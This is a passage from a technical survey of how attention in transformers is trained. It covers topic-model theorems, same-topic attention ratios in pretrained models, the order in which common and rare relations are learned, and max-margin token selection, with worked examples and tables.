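The proof shows that one value of γ between the bounds, √(τT), has a lower loss than any value outside them, but it does not locate the best γ. The bounds are loose, and the leading terms of the loss in the proof allow a sharper estimate. In the limit, these terms are smallest at γ ≈ 6.5τ, where the topic receives about 87% of the attention. A larger share would overshoot because the frozen value matrix still multiplies everything by 1.16.

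The paper's theorem states a constant of 0.58, but the derivation in the appendix works out to 0.37, which would guarantee a share of only 27%. The stated bound holds despite this slip, because the previous estimate puts the optimum far above both figures.

### What the theorem leaves out

The result holds in the limit where the number of topics T and the number of topics per document τ both go to infinity, with τ growing more slowly, while each topic has a fixed number of words (ten is enough). For finite T and τ the loss has no manageable formula, so Li and colleagues computed it numerically for 100 topics of 300 words each, with 20 to 80 topics per document. The loss was lowest in a region whose lower limits for α and β rose with τ, much as the theorem predicts.

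The assumption of three weights still allows at least one of the best attention patterns, because topics are interchangeable and so are the words within each topic. Gradient descent might, however, converge to a different pattern.

A bigger gap is that the theorem, unlike those of Jelassi and colleagues, does not cover gradient descent. Li and colleagues identify the attention weights that would minimize the loss with the value matrix frozen, and rely on experiments to test whether training reaches them.

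### Ratios in trained models

The synthetic experiments used 10 topics of 10 words each and documents of 100 to 150 words, most of which covered 2 to 4 topics. The experiments trained the value, key and query matrices jointly, using cross-entropy loss. When the value matrix came close to having uniform blocks, other words on the same topic received on average 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as words on different topics. The average ratio γ was in the same range.

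That is the predicted direction, but γ ≈ 6.5τ would mean a ratio of at least 13. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used finite documents, few topics and a different loss, but they provide no evidence that training reaches the optimum of the idealized problem. Some runs with plain stochastic gradient descent failed to separate topics at all. Their loss stayed much higher, and all three kinds of pairs ended up with similar attention.

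The paper describes attention to the same word as the largest of the three in most settings, but its averages show this clearly in only one of five. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, other words on the same topic received more attention than the same word. Either order is consistent with the theorem, which constrains only the average of the two.

Real text doesn't come with known topics, so Li and colleagues estimated them by fitting a 100-topic model to a sample of Wikipedia. They removed common function words and kept only the most typical words of each topic, between 0.05% and 0.2% of the vocabulary. In five pretrained language models, they compared the attention between different words on the same topic with the attention between words on different topics. They corrected for document length because longer texts have both lower average weights and more pairs on different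 topics, which would raise the ratio even in an untrained model.

The table gives same-topic averages divided by different-topic averages. The ranges cover three cutoffs for how typical a word had to be.

| Model | Attention, one topic per word | Attention, several topics allowed | Similarity of word embeddings, one topic per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.22–1.32 | 1.13–1.23 | 1.11–1.21 |
| ALBERT | 1.22–1.33 | 1.11–1.23 | 3.24–5.64 |
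| BART | 1.23–1.35 | 1.11–1.27 | 1.63–2.80 |
| RoBERTa | 1.22–1.40 | 1.12–1.19 | 5.24–6.44 |
| ELECTRA | 1.95–2.14 | 1.48–1.70 | 5.98–7.70 |
| BERT, untrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparison with the untrained model shows that the preference for words on the same topic comes from training. The preference is small in four of the five models. If a topic makes up 10% of a text, a ratio of 1.3 raises its share of attention only to about 13%. ELECTRA's ratio is clearly higher, possibly because its main training task is to spot replaced words. This explanation would fit the theorem, in which the ratio matters only where the input word may be a replacement.

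These figures do not test the theorem's bounds, because the number of topics in a real text has no definite value. They also do not establish whether topic is the relation that attention has learned. In BERT, the word pairs that occur together most often received 12% to 14% more attention than pairs on the same topic. Embeddings (the learned vectors that represent words at the input) were instead more similar for pairs on the same topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.43 to 0.47, compared with about 0.32 for the frequent pairs.

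A model can also store topics in its embeddings, as the last column of the table suggests. Li and colleagues prove that if attention is frozen at a plain average, training the embeddings alone can still give a near-optimal loss, and that the best embeddings are on average more similar for words in the same topic than for words in different topics. RoBERTa's attention ratio is about the same as BERT's, but its embeddings separate the topics far more strongly. A low attention ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned topics.

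### When the preference reverses

Without the penalty on large entries, the value matrix often ends up nearly diagonal. A diagonal matrix uses each word only to predict itself and contains no information about which words belong together, but under uniform attention it works as well as uniform blocks do. In an infinitely long document, every word of a topic is equally frequent, so predicting each word in proportion to its own frequency gives the same result as first adding up the frequencies of all the words in its topic.

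The best attention weights depend on whether the matrix has uniform blocks or is diagonal. Suppose the network is given the correct word, "sonata", at a selected position. With uniform blocks, attending to "violin" helps, because "violin" supports every word about music, including "sonata". With a diagonal matrix, "violin" supports only itself, which is the wrong word, so the useful tokens are other copies of "sonata".

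In this case, a second theorem shows that the best β lies between a constant times τ and a constant times T, and that the best α is less than β/((v − 1)a). For topics of ten words, α is at most about 13% of β. Since β can be very large, α could be above or below 1. The theorem therefore allows other words on the same topic to receive less attention than words on different topics, but does not prove that they do.

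The experiments found one. Dividing the published averages by the average weight of words on different topics gives these ratios:

| Pair | Value matrix close to uniform blocks | Value matrix close to diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Different words, same topic (α) | 1.4–1.7 | 0.7 |
| Same word (β) | 0.7–2.2 | 36 |
| Average over the topic (γ) | 1.4–1.7 | 4.2 |

The figures for the diagonal case are averages over 7 of the 10 runs at each of two learning rates. Li and colleagues left out the other runs because the diagonal pattern was weak or absent in them.

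In the diagonal models, "sonata" gave less attention to "violin" than to "polynomial", although the data came from the same kind of topic model. The topic as a whole still received more attention per word than other topics, but only because of the repeated words. The value matrix had changed which pairs were worth attending to, so someone who measured α from the attention weights alone might wrongly conclude that training had failed to find the topics or had learned to avoid them.

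### Reading a ratio together with the values

The same problem arises in any attention layer, because a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In terms of the usefulness u from the gradient formula, the contribution of a related token j to reducing the loss, relative to that of an unrelated token k, is roughly

R × uⱼ/uₖ

If the attention ratio R is 1.3 and the related token is three times as useful as the unrelated one, it contributes 3.9 times as much. If R is 10 but the related token is only one-twentieth as useful, it contributes half as much.

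Differences of this kind are common in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) compared attention weights with the lengths of the transformed value vectors in BERT. The token that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little to the output, because its vectors were short. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Frequent words also had short vectors, which reduced their contribution, while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

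The direction of a token's value vector can matter even more than its length. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured how much each token in the language model Llama-3.1-8B added to an attention layer's output, in the direction of that output. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in these contributions. Multiplying the weights by the relative length of the value vectors raised this to 58%, and multiplying them instead by the vectors' alignment with the output raised it to 83%. For the first token in a text, which often receives a lot of attention, the weights alone explained only 8%.

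Similar attention patterns can have very different effects on a model's output. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. In many of these models, a few image tokens receive a large share of the attention whatever the question is. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these tokens received 70% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but their combined contribution was only 11% as long as the output vector. Removing that contribution hardly changed the output's direction (cosine similarity 0.994). In Gemma-4-12B, such tokens received a similar share, 62%, but their value vectors were of ordinary length. Their combined contribution was 1.2 times as long as the output vector, because other tokens partly cancelled it, and removing it changed the output's direction substantially (cosine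 similarity 0.67).

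## Which relations and which layers are learned first?

Attention weights and value vectors settle at different rates during training, and the model learns some relations before others. The order matters because a model whose training stops early lacks whatever it would have learned later.

### Common features before rare ones

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions from examples in its prompt. Each prompt lists items with their numbers and ends with a query, an item whose number is missing, such as "Oslo −3, Lima 2, Oslo −3, Cairo 5, Lima ?". The numbers change with every prompt, so the model can't memorise them and must find the earlier example of the same city. The related pairs are the query and the examples that match it. In the actual data, each item is one of K orthogonal vectors, called features,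 and its number is a random linear function of the vector.

The value matrix is fixed so that each example passes on its number, and the prediction is the attention-weighted average of these numbers. Only the scores change during training. They start at zero, and training uses the population loss. For a query with feature k, the proof tracks two kinds of score:

- Aₖ, the score with examples that have the same feature
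- Bₖₙ, the score with examples that have a different feature n.

Write aₘ for the share of attention that goes to all the examples with feature m. The expected loss on a query with feature k is then

½ [(1 − aₖ)² + S], where S = Σₘ≠ₖ aₘ²

In the terms of the gradient formula, the usefulness of the query's own feature is 1 − aₖ, and the usefulness of another feature n is −aₙ. An unrelated feature therefore does more harm the more attention it already receives. If pₖ is the probability that the query has feature k and η is the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the scores by about

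- η pₖ aₖ [(1 − aₖ)² + S] for Aₖ
- η pₖ aₙ [S − aₙ − aₖ(1 − aₖ)] for Bₖₙ.

The first expression is never negative, so Aₖ never falls. The second can have either sign.

If all K features are equally common, each starts with about 1/K of the attention. Aₖ then grows at a rate of order 1/K², while each Bₖₙ changes at a rate of order 1/K³. In the first phase of training, the query's own feature gains a substantial share of the attention. In the second, the loss converges to near its minimum.

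Now suppose that half of all items are "Oslo" and that 100 other cities share the rest, with 0.5% each. A query about Oslo starts with half its attention on the Oslo examples, so it goes straight to the final phase. At the first step, its score with those examples grows about 2,000 times as fast as the corresponding score for a rare city. A factor of 100 comes from how often the query occurs, and a factor of about 20 comes from the difference in initial attention.

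### Four phases for a rare feature

A query about Lima also starts with half its attention on Oslo, where it does harm. In this example, its score with Oslo at first falls about 20 times as fast as its score with Lima rises. Its scores with the other rare cities even rise slightly, because part of the attention that leaves Oslo goes to them. Huang and colleagues divide what follows into four phases:

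1. The score with the dominant feature falls by about half of ln K, while the other scores stay close to zero.
2. The fall slows, and the rise of Aₖ becomes the larger effect. By the end of the phase, Aₖ has reached at least half of ln K.
3. Aₖ rises faster and faster until it reaches ln K, when the related examples receive a fixed share of the attention.
4. That share approaches 1, and the loss on these queries approaches its minimum.

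The switch from the first phase to the second follows from the two formulas. The downward pressure on the dominant feature is proportional to the square of its share, because the share counts once as the attention weight and once as the harm that attention does. The upward pressure on Aₖ is proportional to the query's own share, about 1/K. The two pressures are equal when the dominant feature's share has fallen to about 1/√K. With 10,000 features, the dominant feature then receives about 1% of the attention, and the related examples still receive only about 0.01%.

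The first phase reduces the loss without teaching the model any answers. In the example with 101 cities, the loss on rare queries falls from 0.62 to about 0.50, which is the loss of a model that always answers zero.

The theorem's upper bound on the number of steps does not depend on K for the dominant feature, but contains a term of order K² ln K for a rare one. Upper bounds alone don't prove which feature is learned first, but the order follows from the update formulas. A rare query occurs with a probability of order 1/K, so each step changes its scores by at most order η/K. The score gap has to reach about ln K, which takes at least on the order of K ln K steps. For large K, the rare features are therefore learned later, though they eventually reach the same accuracy as the dominant one.

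This applies to plain gradient descent. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent also reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly in real language models. Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, was less affected, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) found that Adam gave rare tokens less probability than their true frequency in a small language model when it averaged squared gradients over a short window. With a much longer window, the bias was too small to measure. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, learns rare classes more evenly. The order in which a model learns relations therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

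### Strong relations before weak ones

The strength of a relation, as well as its frequency, can affect when it is learned. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies relations that are all present in every prediction but differ in strength. In the main experiment, the next token depends on the previous twelve, split into three groups of four whose influence decreases with distance. A transformer with three attention heads can solve the task by using one head for each group.

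After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, while the other two still attended mainly to the nearest one. By step 1,000, each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

A simplified version of the task, with one position per relation, positional attention and a squared loss, shows why the heads begin alike. From a nearly uniform start, each head's value matrix first moves towards a mixture of the true relations, weighted by their strengths. A position's usefulness is its relation's strength times the amount of that relation already in the value matrix, so it is proportional to the strength squared. For strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the initial ratio of usefulness is 16 to 4 to 1. All the heads are trained to reduce the same error,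 so heads that start nearly equal receive nearly equal gradients.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that identical heads which initially favour the strongest relation all converge to it. With h heads, each value matrix ends up with 1/h of that relation, so that together they supply it exactly once. Symmetry, which is also the obstacle in Cao's ring walk, keeps perfectly identical heads from learning any more relations. In one experiment, all the heads' attention scores started at exactly zero, and the model learned only one pattern.

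With a random start, small differences between the heads grow until one head shifts its attention away from the first position. Its value matrix begins to change while the head still attends mostly to that position, which adds an unwanted term to the output. The other heads cancel this term by moving their value matrices in the opposite direction. This correction becomes unnecessary as the first head's attention shifts. Judging each head separately at this stage would be misleading, because part of one head's contribution only offsets another's.

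Another theorem shows that the departing head converges to the second relation, assuming that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departing head does not return to the first relation. The theorems assume a separate starting point for each phase, so they explain the mechanism but do not prove that a complete training run passes through all the phases. The experiments give some evidence that it does. The stages persisted under several changes to the data and architecture, but they became less distinct as the strengths became more similar. With equal strengths, the model learned one relation first and then the other two together.

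A flat loss curve is weak evidence that attention has stopped learning. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks in which the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Attention was already moving towards the right pattern during the plateau, and directly intervening on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

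### The output usually comes before attention

Huang and colleagues could train attention from the first step because their fixed value matrix already passed on the right information. When the value matrix or the output layer is also trained, it usually changes before attention does, as it did for the image patches and the topic model.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* proves this order for a network in which the query, key and value matrices and a linear output layer train together from random values. The task is to detect whether a text contains both of two target words, such as "Bob" and "banana". Half the training texts contain both, and the rest are split equally among those with only "Bob", only "banana" and neither. Every text also contains one common word, such as "the", and random filler.

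While attention is close to uniform, the output is roughly the sum of a contribution from each word. The common word "the" has to outweigh one target word but not both, so contributions of 2 for "Bob", 2 for "banana" and −3 for "the" solve the task. A text with both targets gets +1, a text with one gets −1, and a text with neither gets −3.

In the first phase of training, the contributions of both targets rise. Texts with only one target then look more like positive examples, and in the paper's simulation the loss on them goes up for a while. These errors push the contribution of "the" below zero. By the end of the phase, the network classifies every training text correctly, although the loss is still large and attention has hardly changed. In the second phase, attention and the output layer change together, and the loss falls close to zero.

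### How the gradients stay in balance

The proof of the second phase requires a condition on the ratio between growth rates, not between attention weights. The paper calls this condition "automatic balancing of gradients".

Each text's pull on the parameters is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. Add up these errors within each type of text, and write E₂ for the total over texts with both targets, E_Bob and E_banana for texts with only one, and E₀ for texts with neither. Apart from a common factor, the contributions of the three words change at these rates:

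- "Bob": E₂ − E_Bob
- "banana": E₂ − E_banana
- "the": E₂ − E_Bob − E_banana − E₀

Suppose the totals are 7, 5, 5 and 0. The rates are then 2, 2 and −3. The output for texts with both targets rises at a rate of 1, and the output for texts with one target falls at a rate of 1, so both types improve equally fast. Late in training, their errors therefore shrink by the same proportion, and the rates stay balanced.

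If the contribution of "the" fell faster, at a rate of 4, the errors on texts with both targets would stop shrinking, because 2 + 2 − 4 is zero. The errors on texts with one target would still shrink, and this would slow the fall of "the". A similar correction keeps the contributions of the two targets about equal. If texts with only "Bob" have larger errors than texts with only "banana", the contribution of "Bob" grows more slowly, so the errors on those texts shrink faster.

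The lemma shows that, from late in the first phase until the end of the second, the rate at which "the" falls is greater than the faster of the two targets' rates by a fixed factor and less than their sum by another fixed factor. If both targets rise at a rate of 2, "the" must fall at a rate strictly between 2 and 4. A second lemma shows that the ratio of E_Bob to E_banana stays close to 1. Together, the two lemmas imply that the loss falls at almost the same rate on all types of text.

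We can infer little from the condition about how selective attention becomes, because the gradients can be well balanced while attention barely distinguishes between tokens. The two targets' scores with each other rise and their scores with "the" fall. But under the paper's assumptions about the network's width and starting values, the learned part of these scores is smaller than the random starting scores and shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. The attention ratio R therefore stays close to 1. The loss can still approach zero because uniform attention is enough for this task, as the sum of 2, 2 and −3 shows.

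### One attention step, taken at the right time

Uniform attention can't solve the task Han and Ghoshdastidar study, which is to decide whether a string contains an unknown target symbol. Each string ends with a fixed probability after every symbol, so strings have no maximum length. Half of all strings contain the target.

For networks without attention, theorists often take a single gradient step on the first layer and then train only the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that this shortcut fails here. Suppose attention starts uniform, is trained for one gradient step of any size, and then stays fixed. If the alphabet has at least nine symbols, then for any starting weights of the output layer, there is a target symbol for which no later training of the output layer can bring the loss below a certain constant.

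The attention gradient depends on the output weights. If these are all zero, attention doesn't change. If they are nonzero but chosen without knowledge of the target, a gradient step can raise the scores of the wrong symbols. Training attention for longer doesn't help if the output layer stays fixed, because for any fixed output layer there is a target that no attention pattern can fit.

A schedule of three phases works:

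1. Take one step on the output layer.
2. Take one large step on the attention scores.
3. Train the output layer until the loss is low.

After the first training step, the target already has a larger output weight than any other symbol. With all weights at zero, the model predicts −1 for every string. This is correct for strings without the target, so only strings that contain it affect the gradient. Each symbol's output weight grows in proportion to its average share of those strings. For an alphabet of 50 symbols, a short calculation gives the target about 2.04 times the weight of any other symbol. Because of this difference, later training can increase attention to the target.

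With 50 symbols, a target loss of 0.1 and a first step of size 20, the theorem requires a second step of size about 20,000. The third phase then takes about 1,800 steps of size 1. No one would train a model like this, but the schedule separates effects that ordinary training mixes. The theorem does not cover training all the layers together. In the experiment with joint training, though, the output weights also separated first. Attention began to move noticeably around step 31 and had almost saturated by step 127.

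Han and Ghoshdastidar compared several schedules on other tasks. The table shows average test accuracy after training from random starting weights. In "even pairs", the model must decide whether the first and last letters of a string match. In the last task, it must recall which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

| Training schedule | Contains one symbol | Contains both of two symbols | Even pairs | Recall of the next token |
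|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three-phase schedule matches joint training on every task except the one with two symbols, where attention alone does about as well. That task used four heads and more than one attention step. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to start with output weights that favoured a target symbol, so their attention had a useful gradient from the beginning. With enough heads, the order of training may matter much less.

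The output layer's lead can also be very short. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) proves that on the even pairs task, both layers grow quickly at first, then attention almost stops changing while the output layer keeps growing slowly. The proof uses a larger step size for attention early in training, so the order of layers depends on the optimizer's settings as well as on the task. In deeper networks, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that the first layer's attention weights approached their final values earlier than those of later layers.

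### Attention that sharpens and then spreads

In the results so far, attention moved towards the right tokens once the other layers made this useful. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which attention first moves towards the wrong ones. In its data, the next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability, and otherwise is drawn at random from a distribution in which one token is much more common than the rest. The current token is therefore the useful one to attend to. The model has one attention layer, and its embeddings, attention and output matrix all start from tiny random values.

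The embeddings and the output matrix grow first. All the embeddings point in the same direction, and those of more frequent tokens are longer. The network then predicts each token in proportion to its overall frequency, whatever the context.

Attention grows next. Because the embeddings differ only in length, the score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, and every token comes to attend most to the most common one. This helps when the current token is the common one and hurts when it is rare. But a single direction in the parameters controls all the scores, and the common token influences it more because it occurs more often and has a longer embedding. With the token frequencies from the paper's experiments (75%, 19%, 5% and 1%), the benefit is about five times the harm, according to the gradient formula. As a side effect, rare tokens come to attend less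 to the useful token than to the common one.

This is the "focus" stage. The growing attention then moves the common token's embedding and the other tokens' embeddings in opposite directions. In the "dilution" stage, rare tokens attend less strongly to the common one. The rare tokens remain indistinguishable from one another for a while, but small differences in their frequencies eventually create a second direction in the embeddings, and the cycle repeats with the next most common token.

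Chen and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained the same simple model on Wikipedia text and on short children's stories. In one Wikipedia example, attention from the word "continue" first spread out, then concentrated on the token for a blank space, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The theory covers only one layer with one head, and its account of the new direction covers only a three-token vocabulary. It seems safest to read the theory as describing early training in small models.

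This resembles the four phases of Huang and colleagues, where a rare query also has to lose a preference for the dominant feature before it can attend strongly to its own. But their scores start equal, and the dominant feature receives more attention only because it has more examples. In Chen and colleagues' model, training itself creates the preference and later removes it. An attention map from the middle of training can therefore show a strong preference for an irrelevant token, and a falling ratio doesn't mean that the model is losing a useful relation.

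### What a model stopped early may lack

If a model learns common relations first, its average loss can be low before it has learned the rare ones. Suppose 99% of queries involve a relation the model has learned perfectly, and on the remaining 1% it does no better than answering zero, which gives a loss of 0.5. The average loss is then 0.005.

When there are many rare relations, failing on all of them noticeably raises the average loss. In the example with Oslo, the rare cities together account for half of all queries, so the average loss is still about 0.25 when the model has learned only Oslo. But each rare city accounts for 0.5% of queries, so failing on one adds only 0.0025 to the average. The average loss therefore limits how much the model can be missing in total, but it doesn't show which relations the model hasn't learned.

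Large language models show a similar pattern. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token in a given text typically stayed flat, dropped within a limited stretch of training, then flattened again. The average loss fell smoothly because these drops came at different times. Rare tokens were learned later than frequent ones, and tokens whose prediction required a long context were learned later than tokens predictable from a few preceding words. The finding about context is closer to the subject of the theorems, since predicting from a long context usually requires the model to find a distant related token. However, the paper measured losses rather than attention, so the late drops could also reflect changes in other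 parts of the network.

The average loss can fall even while the loss on rare words rises. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models with larger vocabularies had a lower loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and a higher loss on the rarest 20,000. The overall loss fell because the frequent words dominate it.

Accuracy is also an unreliable signal for when to stop training. The co-occurrence network classifies every training text correctly before its attention has changed. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task with one symbol, the schedule that stops after the attention step gives perfect test accuracy but leaves the training loss at 0.47, compared with about 0.001 for joint training. Finding out whether a model has learned a rare relation requires testing it on examples that depend on that relation.

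Stopping early can still be the right choice when data are scarce. Yüksel and colleagues found that models trained on smaller datasets went through fewer stages, and that at the best stopping point they used only the strongest relations. With 600 training sequences, the model gave the third group of positions very little weight even after it had begun to overfit. It could not have learned that relation reliably from so little data.

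## Does the gap keep growing as training continues?

The score gap may keep growing after a model has found a relation. In the teacher models of Zhang and colleagues, it grew for as long as training lasted. Theorems about other settings differ mostly on how fast attention changes, which depends on what else trains alongside it. In some theorems, scores grow forever and one token ends up with all the attention, while *Scan and Snap* concludes that attention nearly freezes with several tokens still sharing it.

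### Growth with a fixed output layer

In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) train a single query vector p and hold the rest of the network fixed. This vector has the same role as the placeholder in "The dogs by the gate bark". Each token has a key and a fixed support, a number that measures how strongly the token's value supports the correct label. The output is the attention-weighted average of the tokens' supports. In the gradient formula, a token's usefulness is its support multiplied by a positive factor that all tokens in the input share.

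An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the loss is lowest when the token with the most support gets all the attention. Softmax reaches that point only in the limit, so a longer p in the right direction always lowers the loss a little more. But the gains shrink, because the attention left on other tokens and the gradient are both proportional to exp(−gap). The attention ratio R therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps t, and the gap grows as ln t. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds 2.3 to the gap, as does going from 10,000 to 100,000.

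Growth this slow can look like a plateau. In one of the paper's simulations with a constant step size, the length of p appeared to level off, although according to the theory it grows forever.

### The margin problem

While p gets longer, its direction settles. To find the limiting direction, choose one token in each training input and look for the shortest p that satisfies

p · (key of the chosen token − key of the other token) ≥ 1

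for every other token in every input. The left side is a score gap, so p must favour the chosen token by at least 1 everywhere. Among all queries of a given length, the solution's direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. That smallest gap is the margin. Support vector machines, an older method for separating two classes of points, solve the same kind of problem.

Suppose the key of "dogs" minus the key of "by" is (2, 0), and the key of "dogs" minus the key of "gate" is (0, 1). The conditions are then 2p₁ ≥ 1 and p₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (0.5, 1). If training has reached p = (10, 10), the gaps are 20 for "by" and 10 for "gate". "Gate" gets about 22,000 times as much attention as "by" and causes nearly all the remaining error. Gradient descent therefore increases p₂ and hardly changes p₁ until the two gaps are about equal. When p is long, only the closest rivals affect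 the gradient, which is why the direction of p converges.

### Locally optimal tokens

Attention may not choose the best token. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the margin solution for the best token when there is one training input and all its other tokens have equal support. In general, they prove only local convergence, which depends on where training starts.

The chosen token's neighbours are the tokens whose gap from it is exactly 1 in the margin problem. A choice of tokens is locally optimal if, in every input, the chosen token has more support than its neighbours. Tokens with a gap larger than 1 may have more support than the chosen token. If p is long enough at the start and close enough to the margin direction for a locally optimal choice, gradient descent keeps it near that direction and its length grows without bound.

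A one-dimensional example shows how the best token can lose. Let p be a single number and let an input have three tokens:

| Token | Key | Attention score | Support for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | p | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −p | 5 |

C is the best token, and gradient descent finds it when p starts at 0. But if p starts above about 2.15, p rises without limit and A's share of the attention approaches 100%. At that threshold, A already has 88% of the attention, B has 10% and C has 1%. Raising p then takes attention mainly from B, which has no support, and C's weight is too small for its high support to matter.

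Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attention maps became sparser as the last layer's query-key matrix grew, which is what the theory predicts. They did not test whether the selected patches were the best ones.

A follow-up, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (2023), extends the connection to self-attention but leaves open how fast the direction converges and where it ends up from an arbitrary start. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, answer both questions for a special case in which tokens are nearly at right angles and all tokens except the best have equal support. If the initial weights are small, training then selects the best token, whatever direction the weights start in. They use normalised gradient descent,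 which divides each gradient by its length so that every step covers the same distance. The weights then grow in proportion to t instead of ln t, and the best token's share of attention approaches 1 exponentially fast.

### A hard part and a soft part

Text often has several acceptable continuations, so the right attention pattern may be a mixture. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the margin result that allows for this. In its model, the next token always occurs in the input, and the probability of predicting it equals its share of the attention. The loss is minus the logarithm of that share.

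The last token of the input supplies the query, and the theorem uses a separate token-priority graph for each possible last token. Each training example adds arrows to the graph for its last token, from the correct next token to each other token in the input. If a path of one or more arrows leads from one token to another but not back, the first has strict priority over the second. If paths lead both ways, the two tokens belong to the same group.

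Consider five training examples that end in a question mark:

- "tea coffee ?" followed by "tea" (twice)
- "tea coffee ?" followed by "coffee" (once)
- "tea water ?" followed by "tea"
- "water ?" followed by "water".

Arrows run both ways between "tea" and "coffee", so these two tokens form a group. An arrow runs from "tea" to "water", but no path leads back, and arrows run from all three drinks to the question mark. The order is "tea" and "coffee" first, then "water", then the question mark.

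Li and colleagues prove that the combined query-key matrix W approaches the form

W ≈ C × W_hard + W_soft

where C grows without bound. The hard part solves a margin problem that requires a gap of at least 1 for strict priority and exactly 0 within a group. If the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, it gives "tea" and "coffee" a score of 0.75, "water" −0.25 and the question mark −1.25. The soft part stays finite and divides attention within the group. "Tea" was the right answer to "tea coffee ?" twice as often as "coffee", so its score settles ln 2, or 0.69, above that of "coffee".

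With the soft part already in place, the new input "tea coffee water ?" gets these attention weights:

| C | "tea" | "coffee" | "water" | "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 17% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 54% | 27% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | 65% | 33% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 67% | 33% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

One layer can contain both kinds of gap, since the ratio of "tea" to "coffee" is 2 in every row while the ratio of "tea" to "water" grows forever.

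Strict priority doesn't depend on how often an example occurs. A single example putting "tea" above "water" was enough to make the gap grow without bound, and a single contrary example would be enough to stop that growth. If "tea water ?" led to "tea" 999 times and to "water" once, and no other examples involved the two words, the ratio would settle at 999 and the gap at 6.9. Most pairs of common words in a large body of text probably have examples in both directions, so many of their gaps would have a finite limit even in this theory.

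The proof depends on the logarithmic loss. This loss becomes infinite if a correct answer loses all its attention, so training cannot reduce the attention on "coffee" to zero. It also makes the problem convex, and gradient descent reaches the same solution from any starting point. When Li and colleagues used a squared loss and a more general output layer, gradient descent often converged to a local solution with one token per input.

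### Finite training time and unseen sentences

The hard and soft parts describe a limit but don't show how long training takes to get near it. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) gives explicit rates for a related model. In its data, each word has its own partner, the word that comes next when the first word is the only one in the sentence. In a longer sentence, the next word is the partner of one of the words already there, and attention has to identify that word.

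For each possible last word, word x ranks above word x′ if some training sentence contained both and the next word was the partner of x but not that of x′. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of words are ranked and others are not. Words with others below them and none above are optimal, and words with others above them and none below are non-optimal. Words that are never ranked against another word are non-comparable. The proof excludes words that are above one word and below another, such as "water" in the example with drinks.

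Huang and colleagues first train the output layer on the pairs of partners, then freeze it and train attention, using normalised gradient descent both times. They prove that the attention matrix grows in proportion to t, that its direction approaches the margin solution with an error of order (ln t)²/t, and that the optimal words' share of attention is at least

1 / (1 + L exp(−ct))

where L is the length of the longest sentence and c is a positive constant for a given dataset and step size. For L = 100, the bound reaches 50% when ct is 4.6 and 99% when it is 9.2. But c shrinks as L grows, and the guarantee starts only after a number of steps that grows with the fourth power of L. The theorem also requires each sentence to contain at least as many optimal tokens as copies of any one non-optimal word.

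The same analysis predicts what happens on some sentences that never occurred in training. Let S, V, O and P stand for subject, verb, object and punctuation, and let the training sentences be SVOP, VOP, OPP and PSV. S's partner is V, V's is O, O's is P, and P's is S. For inputs ending in P, the only comparison comes from "OP". The next token there is P, which is O's partner, so O ranks above P. The margin solution gives O a score of ½, P a score of −½, and S and V, which never occur in such inputs, a score of 0.

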